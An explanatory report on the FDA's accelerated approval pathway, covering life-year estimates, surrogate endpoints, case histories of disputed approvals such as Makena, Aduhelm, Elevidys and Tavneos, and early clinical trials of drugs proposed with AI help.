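Estimates of the life-years gained in breast cancer differ greatly, even per patient. In *Clinical Benefits of the Accelerated Approval Program in Oncology*, a conference abstract from a consultancy, Ortendahl and Epstein (2024) estimated a gain of nearly 160,000 life-years for 233,305 patients, or about eight months each. Naci and colleagues found 1,648 life-years for 31,245 patients, or 19 days each. Ortendahl and Epstein counted only drugs that the FDA later converted to regular approval, so their average excludes withdrawn drugs. Their figure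 is also hard to believe because it is about 60 percent of Benedict's total for all cancers.

### Where the gains came from

Three approvals produced 68 percent of the life-years gained in Medicare: nivolumab for melanoma, pembrolizumab for the most common kind of lung cancer, and the chemotherapy drug pemetrexed combined with pembrolizumab for a similar group of patients. Of the 90 indications, 41 produced no gain and four shortened lives on average. Ten gave patients six months or more of added life.

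Drugs for melanoma and lung cancer went to 29 percent of the patients and cost about $2.9 billion, but produced 75 percent of the life-years. Drugs for all other cancers cost about $17 billion and produced roughly 19,000 life-years, at about $900,000 each. For breast cancer alone, each life-year cost $4.5 million.

Benedict's results also suggest that some drugs helped much more than others. In *Cancer patients need more time. Accelerated approval helps give them that*, Johnson & Johnson reports that drugs for rare diseases accounted for 145,413 of the life-years but treated only 264,061 of the patients. That is 0.55 life-years per patient for rare diseases and 0.18 per patient for other diseases.

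Patterson and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should count patients and their extra years of life, instead of giving every drug equal weight. A simple count of successes does hide the size of the benefit, but counting patients alone makes little difference. Among the Medicare indications where it is known whether the drug extended survival, it did so in 47 percent, and those indications accounted for 48 percent of the patients. Patterson and colleagues also point out that a drug may work about as well as an existing treatment without beating it. Such a drug could help patients who can't tolerate the existing one, but it would add nothing to either total.

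### Why failed drugs reached so many patients

As the cohort studies found, confirmation was quicker for drugs with a survival benefit, so patients had a shorter period of early access to them. Among six breast cancer indications, early access lasted an average of 16.3 months for the three that extended survival and 36.4 months for the other three.

If half the drugs worked and equal numbers of patients started each drug every month, the share of patients taking a drug that worked would be 16.3 ÷ (16.3 + 36.4), or 31 percent. That share falls further as failures take longer to resolve. The same effect may help explain why, in 2020, 17,455 Medicare patients received early-access drugs that did not extend survival and 9,517 received drugs that did. Good drugs had left the early-access group when the FDA converted them to regular approval, while failures were still in it. Naci and colleagues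 suggest that weaker evidence at approval could be another reason.

To see how much the delays mattered, they recalculated their results with early access capped at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial. The cost fell by about a third, to $178,728 per life-year, which is still above the usual threshold. Delay therefore explains only part of the poor value, and high prices and small benefits explain much of the rest.

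The cap was applied only in a calculation, and a real deadline would be harder to enforce without losing good drugs for slow-growing cancers. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reports that many studies the FDA ordered on products already on sale are behind schedule or overdue.

The life-year totals are also misleading because both teams stop crediting new patients' gains to accelerated approval once the FDA converts a good drug to regular approval, although those patients benefit just as much. A slow trial of an excellent drug therefore makes accelerated approval look more valuable. Both teams also assume that without accelerated approval each drug would have arrived on its conversion date, but the cohort studies showed that nobody can verify this.

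### Faster trials and investment in research

Both estimates take the list of drugs as given, so they leave out any drug that exists only because its developer expected to sell it early. Kaltenboeck and colleagues write that accelerated approval now also solves an economic problem by letting small companies start earning money sooner. Vital Transformation's *Calculating the Value and Impact of Accelerated Approvals* estimates that a three-year delay would make 33 to 66 percent of these drugs unprofitable to develop. The wide range shows how much the estimate depends on the consultancy's assumptions about costs and revenue.

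*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013; final version 2015) provides better evidence and is the source of the earlier estimate of how much shorter waits raise research investment. American patents last 20 years, and companies usually file for them long before a drug goes on sale, so each year of testing takes away a year of protected sales. The economists compare two prostate cancer trials. A company funded a three-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, while the government funded an 18-year trial in patients with early disease.

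The economists matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival rates for the patients eligible to join them. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread, which had a five-year survival rate of about 10 percent, and around 6,000 for cancers that had not spread, which had a rate of about 70 percent. This difference may exist because researchers had fewer ideas for treating early cancers, so the economists looked for cancers where long survival did not mean long trials.

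The FDA has long accepted blood counts and related measures as surrogate endpoints for leukaemias and lymphomas. At a given survival rate, these blood cancers had 112 percent more trials than other cancers. The difference was close to zero where patients died quickly and grew as survival lengthened, as one would expect if surrogates attracted research by shortening trials.

Survival also improved more in blood cancers than in other cancers. Budish and colleagues estimate that if survival in other cancers had improved as much, Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have lived about 890,000 more years in total. Their confidence interval runs from roughly 70,000 to 1.7 million, and blood cancers differ from others in ways the comparison may not account for. Still, the estimate for one year's patients is more than three times Benedict's total for 17 years. If it is roughly right, the effect on which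 drugs companies develop could matter more than earlier access to drugs they would have developed anyway.

This argument requires a good surrogate. The economists' model assumes an ideal one, and they acknowledge in a footnote that an invalid surrogate could increase research without lengthening anyone's life. An invalid surrogate could even draw money away from better drugs. Suppose a company can afford to develop only one of two drugs. Drug A has a 60 percent chance of shrinking tumours and a 10 percent chance of lengthening life. For drug B, the chances are 30 and 20 percent. B is the better investment if approval depends on survival, but A is better if approval depends on tumour shrinkage. Choosing A halves patients' chance of getting a drug that lengthens life.

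The essay *Cancer medicines* argues that this has already happened, and that companies favour whichever surrogate gets a drug to market fastest, whether or not it is valid. Naci and colleagues cite research showing that the prices of accelerated approval drugs don't rise when a trial confirms longer survival, so companies gain little from producing that evidence. The Institute for Progress notes that companies have routinely paid over $100 million for vouchers that shorten an FDA review by four to six months.

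A surrogate that attracted useful research with one generation of drugs can attract poor candidates later, as blood cancers show. Budish and colleagues considered the surrogates for these cancers valid and uncontroversial, and survival gains up to 2003 gave that view some support. But in the Medicare study, lymphoma drugs as a group cost an extra $2.8 billion and produced no gain in life-years, and possibly a small loss. The PI3K inhibitors had also shrunk lymphomas without helping patients live longer.

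### Depending on a few large winners

The three approvals behind about two-thirds of the Medicare gain all relied on one biological discovery. Nivolumab and pembrolizumab release the same brake on the immune system, and the third approval was for a combination that included pembrolizumab. The other 87 approvals gained an average of about seven weeks per patient across all 178,708 patients. A decade without a comparable discovery could have much worse results under the same rules.

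The size of the largest gain is also uncertain. Nivolumab had three accelerated approvals for melanoma, and Naci and colleagues could not clearly tell from insurance claims which one applied to each patient. They assigned all the patients to the approval with the largest survival benefit. When they assigned the patients to the other approvals instead, the cost per life-year rose.

A small trial of an early-acceptance policy could easily mislead. A random sample of ten of the 90 indications would have a 70 percent chance of missing all three of the big winners, which would make early access seem to achieve little. A sample that included nivolumab would make it look excellent. It is also unclear whether regulators could identify the winners beforehand. Experts interviewed by Kaltenboeck and colleagues thought a large effect on the surrogate was a good sign, but in the cohort of 102 converted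 cancer drugs, response rate was almost unrelated to how quickly confirmation came.

Anyone who accepts candidates early therefore has to keep the rare winners while removing the failures quickly. Suppose an authority accepts 100 candidates. Three do 1,000 units of good each during early access, and each of the other 97 does 10 units of harm a year. If the failures stay in use for three years, they do 2,910 units of harm, and the net gain is 90 units. If the authority removes them after one year, the net gain is 2,030. Rejecting one winner by mistake would lose 1,000 units of good, so a stricter entry test could easily do more harm than good.

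If AI doubled the number of candidates without adding any successes, removing the 197 failures after one year would still produce a net gain of 1,030 units, but keeping them in use for three years would produce a net loss of 2,910.

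## Case histories of disputed approvals and withdrawals

Unlike the authority in that example, real regulators often can't remove failed drugs within a year, because companies appeal, patients testify and doctors keep prescribing them. Detailed public records of a few bitter disputes show how this happens.

These case histories can show which step caused a delay, and even one can refute the idea that a particular safeguard always works. Like the well-known trials, they can't show how often companies keep their promises.

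### Makena

Doctors gave weekly injections of the hormone Makena to pregnant women who had already had a preterm baby, hoping to prevent another. In a government-funded trial of 463 women, published in 2003, 36 percent of those on the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent on placebo. The FDA granted accelerated approval in February 2011, reasoning that fewer early births should mean healthier babies. The first seller initially charged $1,500 for an injection that pharmacies had been making for $10 to $20.

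The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, had enrolled its first patients in 2009, more than a year before approval, but it did not finish until 2018. Many American doctors already prescribed the hormone because of the 2003 trial, so a woman who could get it from her own doctor had little reason to accept a one-in-three chance of a placebo. The researchers recruited mostly abroad, especially in Russia and Ukraine, and fewer than a quarter of the 1,708 women were American.

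The results came out in March 2019. Eleven percent of the women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent on placebo. Rates of serious illness or death among the babies were also similar, at 5.6 and 5.0 percent.

The company objected that PROLONG had tested the wrong women. Only 22 percent of the trial's placebo group gave birth before 37 weeks, a far smaller share than in the first trial, so these women were at much lower risk. The company also argued that Black women, who have more preterm births, would lose the only approved treatment. The first point was reasonable, but FDA staff found no clear benefit among the American participants or in any higher-risk group.

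In October 2019 the FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawing Makena. The agency formally proposed withdrawal a year later, and the company, by then owned by Covis, asked for a hearing. At the hearing, in October 2022, the advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on sale. In March 2023 Covis offered to withdraw Makena gradually, so that women could finish their treatment. The FDA refused and ended the approval in April, 12 years after granting it and four years after the negative result.

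### Avastin for breast cancer

Avastin starves tumours by blocking the growth of blood vessels. In women with advanced breast cancer, adding it to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel raised median progression-free survival from about 6 months to 11, but the women did not clearly live longer. The FDA gave this use accelerated approval in February 2008, after its advisers narrowly voted against it.

By mid-2009 results were available from two more trials, which mostly paired Avastin with different chemotherapy drugs. In these trials Avastin delayed the cancer's growth by only one to three months, again without lengthening life, and some women had serious bleeding or holes in the bowel wall. The advisers voted 12 to 1 in July 2010 to remove the approval, and the FDA proposed doing so that December.

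Genentech, the maker of Avastin, demanded a hearing. It argued that the drug might work better with paclitaxel than with other drugs, and offered to test this in a new trial if the FDA kept the approval. At the hearing in June 2011, women who had done well on Avastin pleaded to keep it. Their testimony was sincere, but it couldn't show whether the drug worked, because women who had died while taking it were not there and nobody knew how long the speakers would have lived without it. The panel voted 6 to 0 against Genentech, and the commissioner withdrew the approval in November.

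Karas's 2025 law review article, *Redressing the Harm of Accelerated Approval*, calls the Avastin withdrawal "arduous" and notes that the FDA has rarely forced a withdrawal. The agency took 11 months to go from proposal to decision, even though the evidence was fairly clear and Avastin would stay on sale for other cancers.

Genentech later ran a trial of Avastin with paclitaxel in 481 women, hoping that a blood test would identify those who benefited most, as EGFR mutations had for gefitinib. Avastin delayed the cancer's growth by about two months, and the blood test did not predict who would benefit. European regulators had meanwhile kept the combination on the market. They had seen largely the same evidence as the FDA, so the outcome also depended on how much each regulator valued a delay in tumour growth.

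### Aduhelm and Leqembi

Aduhelm removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because they seemed certain to fail. In a later analysis of one of them, patients on the high dose declined 22 percent more slowly than those on placebo. The other trial showed no such benefit.

In November 2020 none of the FDA's outside advisers voted to accept the favourable trial as the main evidence that Aduhelm worked. At the same meeting the FDA's head of neuroscience, Billy Dunn, said the agency would not use amyloid as a surrogate, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s Accelerated Approval Pathway Drives Momentum for Intractable, Fatal Diseases*. Seven months later the FDA granted accelerated approval because the drug reduced amyloid. Three advisers resigned, including the neurologist Joel Perlmutter, who told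 BioSpace that nobody had proved that reducing amyloid "predicts clinical benefit". Kaltenboeck and colleagues recount that a congressional investigation later raised the possibility that the FDA had used accelerated approval to get around insufficient clinical evidence.

The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial of Aduhelm. The drug caused swelling or small bleeds in the brains of about 40 percent of patients on the high dose. It initially cost $56,000 a year, and in April 2022 Medicare decided to pay for it only for patients in approved trials. Few people took it, and in January 2024 Biogen abandoned both the drug and the unfinished trial, so nobody found out whether the drug worked. Biogen said its reasons had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness. Medicare's restriction had done more than the FDA to end Aduhelm's use.

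The FDA granted accelerated approval to Leqembi, a similar drug from Eisai and Biogen, in January 2023, when results from its large trial were already available. The agency converted this to full approval six months later, in July, whereas the plan for Aduhelm allowed nearly nine years for confirmation. Leqembi slowed cognitive decline by about 27 percent, a modest effect that gives some support to amyloid as a surrogate.

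BioSpace argues that critics overlook the "therapeutic momentum" an early approval creates, noting that two more amyloid drugs soon followed Aduhelm. But the main trials of both drugs began before the FDA approved Aduhelm, so the approval can't explain why companies started them, though it may have encouraged other research.

### Sarepta's drugs for Duchenne

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy can't make working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. Most stop walking by their early teens and die as young adults. Sarepta's drug eteplirsen makes muscle cells skip part of the dystrophin gene's instructions so they can produce a shortened form of the protein. It suits about 13 percent of patients.

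The main study of Sarepta's drug eteplirsen had 12 boys, whose dystrophin rose to an average of less than 1 percent of the normal level. In April 2016 the FDA's advisers voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that Sarepta had not shown the drug to be effective, and the agency's own reviewers recommended rejection. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled them, and the drug received accelerated approval in September. According to an internal FDA account of the dispute, Woodcock had warned that without approval Sarepta would lack the money to keep studying eteplirsen and related drugs.

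The FDA wanted results from a confirmatory trial by 2021, but the trial began only in 2020. Nine years after granting the drug accelerated approval, the agency had still not converted it to full approval. Two similar Sarepta drugs, golodirsen and casimersen, had won accelerated approval in 2019 and 2021, also because they raised dystrophin. Sarepta reported results from their joint confirmatory trial of 225 boys in November 2025. After almost two years, boys on the drugs were not clearly better at climbing steps than those on placebo. Sarepta blamed disruption from the pandemic and said it would still discuss converting the approvals.

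Sarepta's gene therapy, Elevidys, cost $3.2 million for a single treatment. It delivers a gene for a much smaller, artificial version of dystrophin. FDA reviewers objected that measuring this protein shows only that muscle cells are using the new gene, not that the protein protects them. The advisers voted 8 to 6 in favour, and in June 2023 the FDA granted the therapy accelerated approval for boys aged 4 and 5 who could still walk.

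Experts told BioSpace that surrogates are generally more reliable when they measure the cause of a disease, as viral load did, and gave rare genetic disorders like Duchenne as promising examples. They are right in principle, because missing dystrophin causes Duchenne, but a drug may restore too little dystrophin to help, or a substitute protein may not work as dystrophin does.

Four months after its approval, Elevidys failed its confirmatory trial in 125 boys. Treated boys scored 0.65 points higher than the placebo group on a 34-point scale of movement, a difference that chance could explain. They did better on some secondary measures, such as how quickly they could stand up from the floor. In June 2024 Peter Marks, the official in charge of gene therapies, again overruled reviewers. He converted the accelerated approval to full approval for patients who could walk and added an accelerated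 approval for those who could not.

By June 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment with Sarepta's Elevidys. The FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments in July. The company refused, then agreed within days, and soon resumed supplying boys who could walk. It also cut about 500 jobs, more than a third of its workforce. In November the FDA removed the approval for patients who could not walk and added its strongest safety warning. Elevidys remained on the market in July 2026, but its sales were falling and Sarepta had lost most of its market value in two years, according to *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026).

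Families had good reasons to want these drugs before the evidence was complete. Kristen Secrist, whose son was the first to receive Elevidys outside a trial, described "new hope and a better quality of life". Jeff Chamberlain, a muscular dystrophy researcher, told BioSpace that some patients were gaining strength but "a lot of them are not". The BioSpace article said that "some is better than none". That is true if the other patients lose nothing by being treated, but the deaths showed that treatment could do serious harm. A boy who receives one gene therapy may also be unable to receive a better one later, because his immune system will then attack the virus that carries the gene.

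### Why companies slow down after approval

Once a drug is on sale, the company gains little from finishing the confirmatory trial and can lose a great deal. Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty* describes a study of prescribing for 29 uses of cancer drugs. For most of them, prescribing rose by an average of 23 percentage points after accelerated approval and by only about 1 more after conversion to regular approval, so doctors had largely decided whether to prescribe the drugs before the confirmatory evidence arrived.

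Some delays are outside the company's control. Small companies may lack the money for a large trial, and patients may refuse to join the trial, as many American women did with Makena's. In 2023 Roche stopped selling pralsetinib for one type of thyroid cancer because the confirmatory trial was not feasible.

Parikh's team also found that companies were more likely to finish on time when the FDA let them use less demanding endpoints. Because an agency can improve punctuality by asking for weaker evidence, punctuality is a poor measure of whether a company has kept its promise. The team saw little sign that the FDA reserved this leniency for rare diseases or for trials that would have trouble recruiting patients.

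Patients and employees also come to rely on an approved product. The women at the Avastin hearing feared losing a drug they believed was keeping them alive. Sarepta laid off hundreds of employees when its best-known product ran into trouble. Neither fact shows that a drug works, but both make it harder for officials to withdraw a drug than to refuse it approval.

### The 2022 law and its first use

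The long fight over Makena and anger over Aduhelm helped persuade Congress to act. In an exchange quoted in Central Florida Public Media's *5 things to know about the FDA's flawed approach* (2022), Senator Ron Wyden complained that the FDA had "shied away from using its authority" over late trials. Robert Califf, about to become commissioner for a second time, accepted that the agency's work must not "end with the initial approval".

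In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The agency must set conditions for the trial, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date, and companies must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year.

The law also replaced the old hearing with a quicker procedure. The FDA notifies the company, explains its reasons, and invites public comments. The company can appeal in writing, meet the commissioner or a deputy, and ask for an advisory committee if the FDA has not already consulted one on the question.

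Most of these powers are optional, as KUNC's *The FDA recently gained more leverage over pharmaceutical companies* (2023) emphasises. An agency that was reluctant to confront companies before the law passed can therefore still avoid doing so.

The FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The drug had received accelerated approval in February 2021 because tumours responded in about 24 percent of 97 patients who had exhausted most other treatments. The confirmatory trial compared it with an existing drug in 495 patients. Pepaxto held back the cancer's growth for about two months longer, but median survival was 19.7 months, compared with 25.0 on the existing drug. Although the difference in death rates could have been due to chance, it was worrying.

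The FDA warned doctors in July 2021, and Oncopeptides, the Swedish maker of Pepaxto, stopped selling the drug in the United States that October. The company asked the agency to withdraw the approval, then changed its mind in January 2022, arguing that the drug helped patients who had not had a stem cell transplant. European regulators accepted a version of that argument and approved the drug. The FDA's advisers voted 14 to 2 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks, and the agency ended the approval in February 2024.

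| Drug | Unfavourable result | FDA proposes withdrawal | Approval ends | Time from proposal to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin (breast cancer) | Mid-2009 | December 2010 | November 2011 | 11 months |
| Makena | March 2019 | October 2020 | April 2023 | 30 months |
| Pepaxto | July 2021 | July 2023 | February 2024 | 7 months |

The new procedure was faster than the hearings for Makena and Avastin, but Pepaxto still stayed approved for more than two and a half years after the bad result. Most of that time passed before the FDA made its formal proposal, partly because the law did not yet exist. Pepaxto was also an unusually easy test of the procedure because the company had already stopped selling it. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research group, called the withdrawal a relatively easy decision, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why journalists should scrutinize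 the FDA’s accelerated drug approval process*. A popular drug with large sales would test the procedure better.

In December 2024 and January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on how it would apply the law. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the guidance counts a trial as under way if the company has a realistic completion date, can show progress towards it, and has started enrolling patients. Exceptions need a good justification. Drug labels must also explain what remains uncertain about the benefit. In separate guidance for cancer drugs, the FDA prefers randomised trials and lets a company use one trial for both accelerated and full approval, measuring the surrogate early and survival later.

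This could prevent much of the delay. Trials that started after approval took a median of 18.5 months to begin, according to a 2023 study cited by Precision Medicine Online. But PROLONG, which had enrolled patients before Makena's approval and might well have met all three criteria, still took about nine years. The FDA would do better to ask how many patients have joined, and whether the rest will still join once the drug is on sale.

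Faster withdrawal also does not help people whom a failed drug has already harmed. Karas argues that patients may not understand the risk they are taking, and proposes a compensation fund modelled on the US fund for vaccine injuries. Companies whose drugs are withdrawn would pay part of the cost, which would also give them a financial reason to care whether the surrogate endpoint correctly predicted benefit to patients.

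### Tavneos and overdue studies

FDORA's deadlines apply to accelerated approvals, but the FDA also orders studies of drugs with regular approval. In a September 2026 investigation for KFF Health News, Hilzenrath reported hundreds of late studies, including studies of medical devices. The investigation's leading example was Tavneos, a drug for ANCA-associated vasculitis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks small blood vessels and can destroy the kidneys.

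The FDA gave Tavneos regular approval in October 2021, but required a safety study of 300 patients, partly to assess liver damage. By autumn 2025, the company had enrolled 21. At that pace, enrolling all 300 would take more than 50 years. Meanwhile, the FDA had linked the drug to 76 cases of liver injury, including eight deaths, according to *FDA weighs pulling Amgen drug* in Becker's Hospital Review.

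A study reported by RAPS gives a more favourable picture. For 370 drugs approved between 2016 and 2023, researchers found 88 safety and efficacy trials that had been required or promised, and companies had completed 76 of them by the end of 2023. The two counts don't necessarily conflict, because the KFF investigation also covered devices, and most companies may well finish their trials while hundreds of studies remain late.

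The FDA proposed withdrawing Tavneos in April 2026 because of alleged manipulation of its main trial, not because of the late study. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the agency accuses staff at ChemoCentryx, the original developer, of the manipulation. The trial compared Tavneos with a steroid in 331 patients, and its main measure was how many were in sustained remission after a year. The first analysis, in November 2019, gave a p-value of 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

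Two ChemoCentryx employees, who could see which treatment each patient had received, then picked nine patients for a second assessment. Before sending the cases, they had a statistician check that the expected changes would make the result significant. A doctor who did not know the patients' treatments reassessed the cases and reclassified five Tavneos patients as being in sustained remission. The new p-value was 0.01. ChemoCentryx gave the FDA only the second analysis.

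Five patients, about 3 percent of the Tavneos group, were enough to turn a failed trial into a successful one. The FDA's main review team had recommended against approval even without knowing this. The official who recommended approval cited patients' need for treatments with fewer harmful effects. Even a safety study completed on time would not have revealed the problem. The agency learned of the first analysis, in which the trial had failed, from an expert's report in a shareholder lawsuit in 2025, more than three years after it had approved the drug.

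Amgen, which bought ChemoCentryx in 2022, refused the FDA's request to withdraw Tavneos and asked for a hearing. Amgen (2026) calls the drug "an important treatment option" and says it lets patients take fewer steroids, which can cause diabetes and brittle bones. It quotes a patient named Glen: "Years on corticosteroids took a toll on my body." Amgen chose which patients to quote, but the problem Glen describes is real.

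Amgen also paid the Duke Clinical Research Institute to reassess the trial's main outcomes without knowing who had received which treatment. Duke found sustained remission in 61.4 percent of patients on Tavneos and 52.4 percent on the steroid, with an adjusted difference of 9.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 19.9). This is consistent with Tavneos being a useful drug that works about as well as the steroid and lets patients take much less of it. But it does not show that Tavneos is better, which the FDA had told ChemoCentryx in 2016 would be required for approval.

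Amgen has little financial reason to withdraw Tavneos. The drug earned $459 million in 2025, according to BioSpace's *Amgen Will Not Heed FDA Request To Withdraw Rare Disease Drug Tavneos*, or about $38 million a month. The European Union revoked its approval in August 2026, according to *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol* (Kansteiner, 2026). In the United States, the drug stays on sale until the FDA's commissioner makes a final decision. Sara Brenner may be the one to make it. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reported on 1 December that she had been appointed acting commissioner. She is the third person to lead the agency this year.

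## Clinical trials of treatments proposed by AI

Very few drugs proposed by AI have finished the trials needed to show whether they succeed much more often than other drugs. If they did, regulators could reasonably check them less. *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a survey by IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug makers, reports that the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI by October 2026. The agency has, however, approved a new use for an old drug after an AI system helped to suggest that use.

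### What AI contributed

A new drug depends on two guesses. The first is that blocking or boosting a target, usually a protein, will treat the disease. The second is that a particular molecule will reach the target and act on it without doing too much harm. AI can help choose the target, design the molecule, or match an existing drug to a new disease, and companies call all three kinds of drug "AI-discovered".

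| Drug | Disease | What AI contributed | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Lung scarring | Target and molecule | Promising small trial; phase 3 under way |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Molecule only, and some dispute that it was AI | Succeeded in phase 3; FDA reviewing |
| REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | New use for an old compound | Abandoned |
| Baricitinib | COVID-19 | New use for an approved drug | Approved after large trials |

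These drugs started with different chances of success. Doctors already knew a good deal about baricitinib's side effects, and another drug had already worked by acting on zasocitinib's target, but rentosertib had neither advantage.

Drugs normally go through three phases of trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dosing in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 tests whether it works in a larger group.

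### Rentosertib

In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the damage but don't reverse it.

Insilico Medicine, a company listed in Hong Kong, used one AI system to rank possible drug targets based on data from scarred tissue, known biological networks, scientific papers and patents. The system ranked an enzyme called TNIK first on one of its lists. A second system then designed molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company went from looking for a target to choosing a candidate drug in about 18 months. The paper also reports a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people, who tolerated the drug.

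The phase 2a trial, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, randomly assigned 71 Chinese patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the most air a person can blow out after a deep breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that capacity rose by an average of 98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day. In the 17 on placebo, it fell by an average of 20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6).

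The difference of about 119 ml would be impressive if it were real, since untreated patients lose roughly 200 ml a year. But based on the two published intervals, the difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 ml. The reported decline in the placebo group has also changed. Insilico first announced it as 62.3 ml, according to BioSpace's *Insilico Aces Second Mid-Stage IPF Trial in a Row*, and that figure made the drug's advantage look about a third larger. In a group of 17, a few unusual measurements can change the average that much.

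Seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. Patients most often stopped treatment because of liver damage or diarrhoea. Quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, although patients on the highest dose reported less trouble with coughing.

Lung capacity is also a surrogate endpoint, though a fairly well accepted one. Its decline is often the main measure in trials for this disease (AJMC, 2024), and the FDA approved two older drugs in 2014 largely because they slowed it. Patients who lose capacity faster tend to die sooner, but as with tumour shrinkage, this doesn't guarantee that a drug that preserves capacity will lengthen life.

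In a 12-week trial of 23 people with the same disease, lung capacity stayed steady on another drug, ziritaxestat, and fell on placebo. Two phase 3 trials with about 1,300 patients then found no benefit, and the companies stopped them early, in 2021. AI had no part in choosing ziritaxestat, but a small, short trial can exaggerate any drug's effect.

Insilico's phase 3 trial will compare rentosertib with placebo for 52 weeks in 320 patients, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in July. The first patient received a dose on 9 September. The trial is long enough to show whether the gain in lung capacity lasts, but it probably can't show whether patients live longer. In trials of the older drugs, fewer than one in ten patients on placebo died within a year, so if half of the 320 take a placebo, only about a dozen are likely to die. When it announced the first dose, Insilico Medicine (2026) said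 the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

The company says it usually takes 12 to 18 months to reach a candidate drug, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. Saving one to three years is useful, but clinical trials take longer than that. They have to follow patients while lung scarring progresses, and AI can't speed that up.

### Zasocitinib

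Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval. A phase 3 trial compared it directly with deucravacitinib, a similar pill already on sale. Stein Gold (2026), the trial's principal investigator, reports in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* that after 16 weeks, 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9 percent on deucravacitinib. Patients can see clear skin for themselves, so it is a much better measure of how they fare than a surrogate such as haemoglobin was for voxelotor.

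Takeda, the Japanese company developing the drug, has applied to the FDA with phase 3 data from nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). The agency is giving the application priority review. Its decision is due in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

News reports have called zasocitinib an AI-designed pill. IntuitionLabs traces it to Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger, two American companies that started work on its target, the enzyme TYK2, around 2016. They relied on free energy perturbation, which uses the physics of atoms to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. Whether that counts as AI is partly a matter of taste. The companies also didn't discover the target. Bristol Myers Squibb, which makes deucravacitinib, had shown that blocking TYK2 treats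 psoriasis before zasocitinib entered phase 3.

If the FDA approves zasocitinib, we'll have good evidence that computers can help chemists improve on an existing type of drug. We won't learn much from it about drugs like rentosertib, whose target is also new. Takeda still had to run the usual large trials of zasocitinib.

### REC-994

Cerebral cavernous malformations are clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain that can bleed or cause seizures. To look for a treatment, the founders of Recursion, an American company, used software to compare images of healthy cells with images of cells that lacked a gene linked to the disease. They then tested existing compounds to see which made the abnormal cells look more normal, and one of these compounds became REC-994.

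Recursion gave 62 patients either a placebo or one of two doses of the drug for a year. In September 2024 it reported that the drug appeared safe and that brain scans suggested smaller lesions in patients on the higher dose. But neither the patients nor their doctors reported any clear improvement in symptoms. The effect on the scans didn't last with longer follow-up, and Recursion abandoned the drug in May 2025. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of clinical failures in the field, lists it among several AI-assisted drugs that had setbacks.

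Recursion had relied on proxies, expecting a compound that improved images of cells to shrink lesions on scans, and smaller lesions to mean fewer symptoms. REC-994 improved the cell images, and early scans suggested that it also shrank lesions. If a regulator had approved the drug based on those scans, Recursion might have struggled to recruit patients for further trials, as happened with Makena. Because the drug was not on sale, Recursion could follow the patients for longer and stop when the results were disappointing.

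### Baricitinib

Doctors were already prescribing baricitinib for rheumatoid arthritis when COVID-19 appeared. In February 2020 researchers at BenevolentAI, a London company, searched for approved drugs that might help, using software that links information about drugs, proteins and diseases. They suggested baricitinib because it might both make it harder for the virus to enter lung cells and reduce the inflammation that was killing patients.

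The US National Institutes of Health began a randomised trial of baricitinib in May 2020 and enrolled 1,033 hospital patients in less than two months. All of them received the antiviral drug remdesivir, along with either baricitinib or a placebo. Patients given baricitinib recovered in a median of 7 days, compared with 8 on placebo. Within 28 days, 5.1 percent of the baricitinib group had died, compared with 7.8 percent of the placebo group, but this difference could have been due to chance. The FDA authorised baricitinib for emergency use in November 2020, nine months after it was proposed as a treatment.

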